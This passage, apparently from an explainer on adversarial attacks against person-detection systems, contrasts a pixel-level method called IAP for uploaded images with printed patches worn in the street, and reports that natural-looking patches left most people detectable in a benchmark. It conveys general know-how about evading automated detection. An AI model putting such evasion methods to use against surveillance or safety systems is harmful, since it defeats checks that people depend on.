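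IAP also suits uploaded images, because it starts from the picture's exact pixels and changes their brightness slightly. To hide a printed patch the same way on a street, the attacker would have to match the wall behind it from every angle and in every light. A picture of a dog on a shirt doesn't have to match its background, but in the benchmark, patches of that kind left most people detectable.
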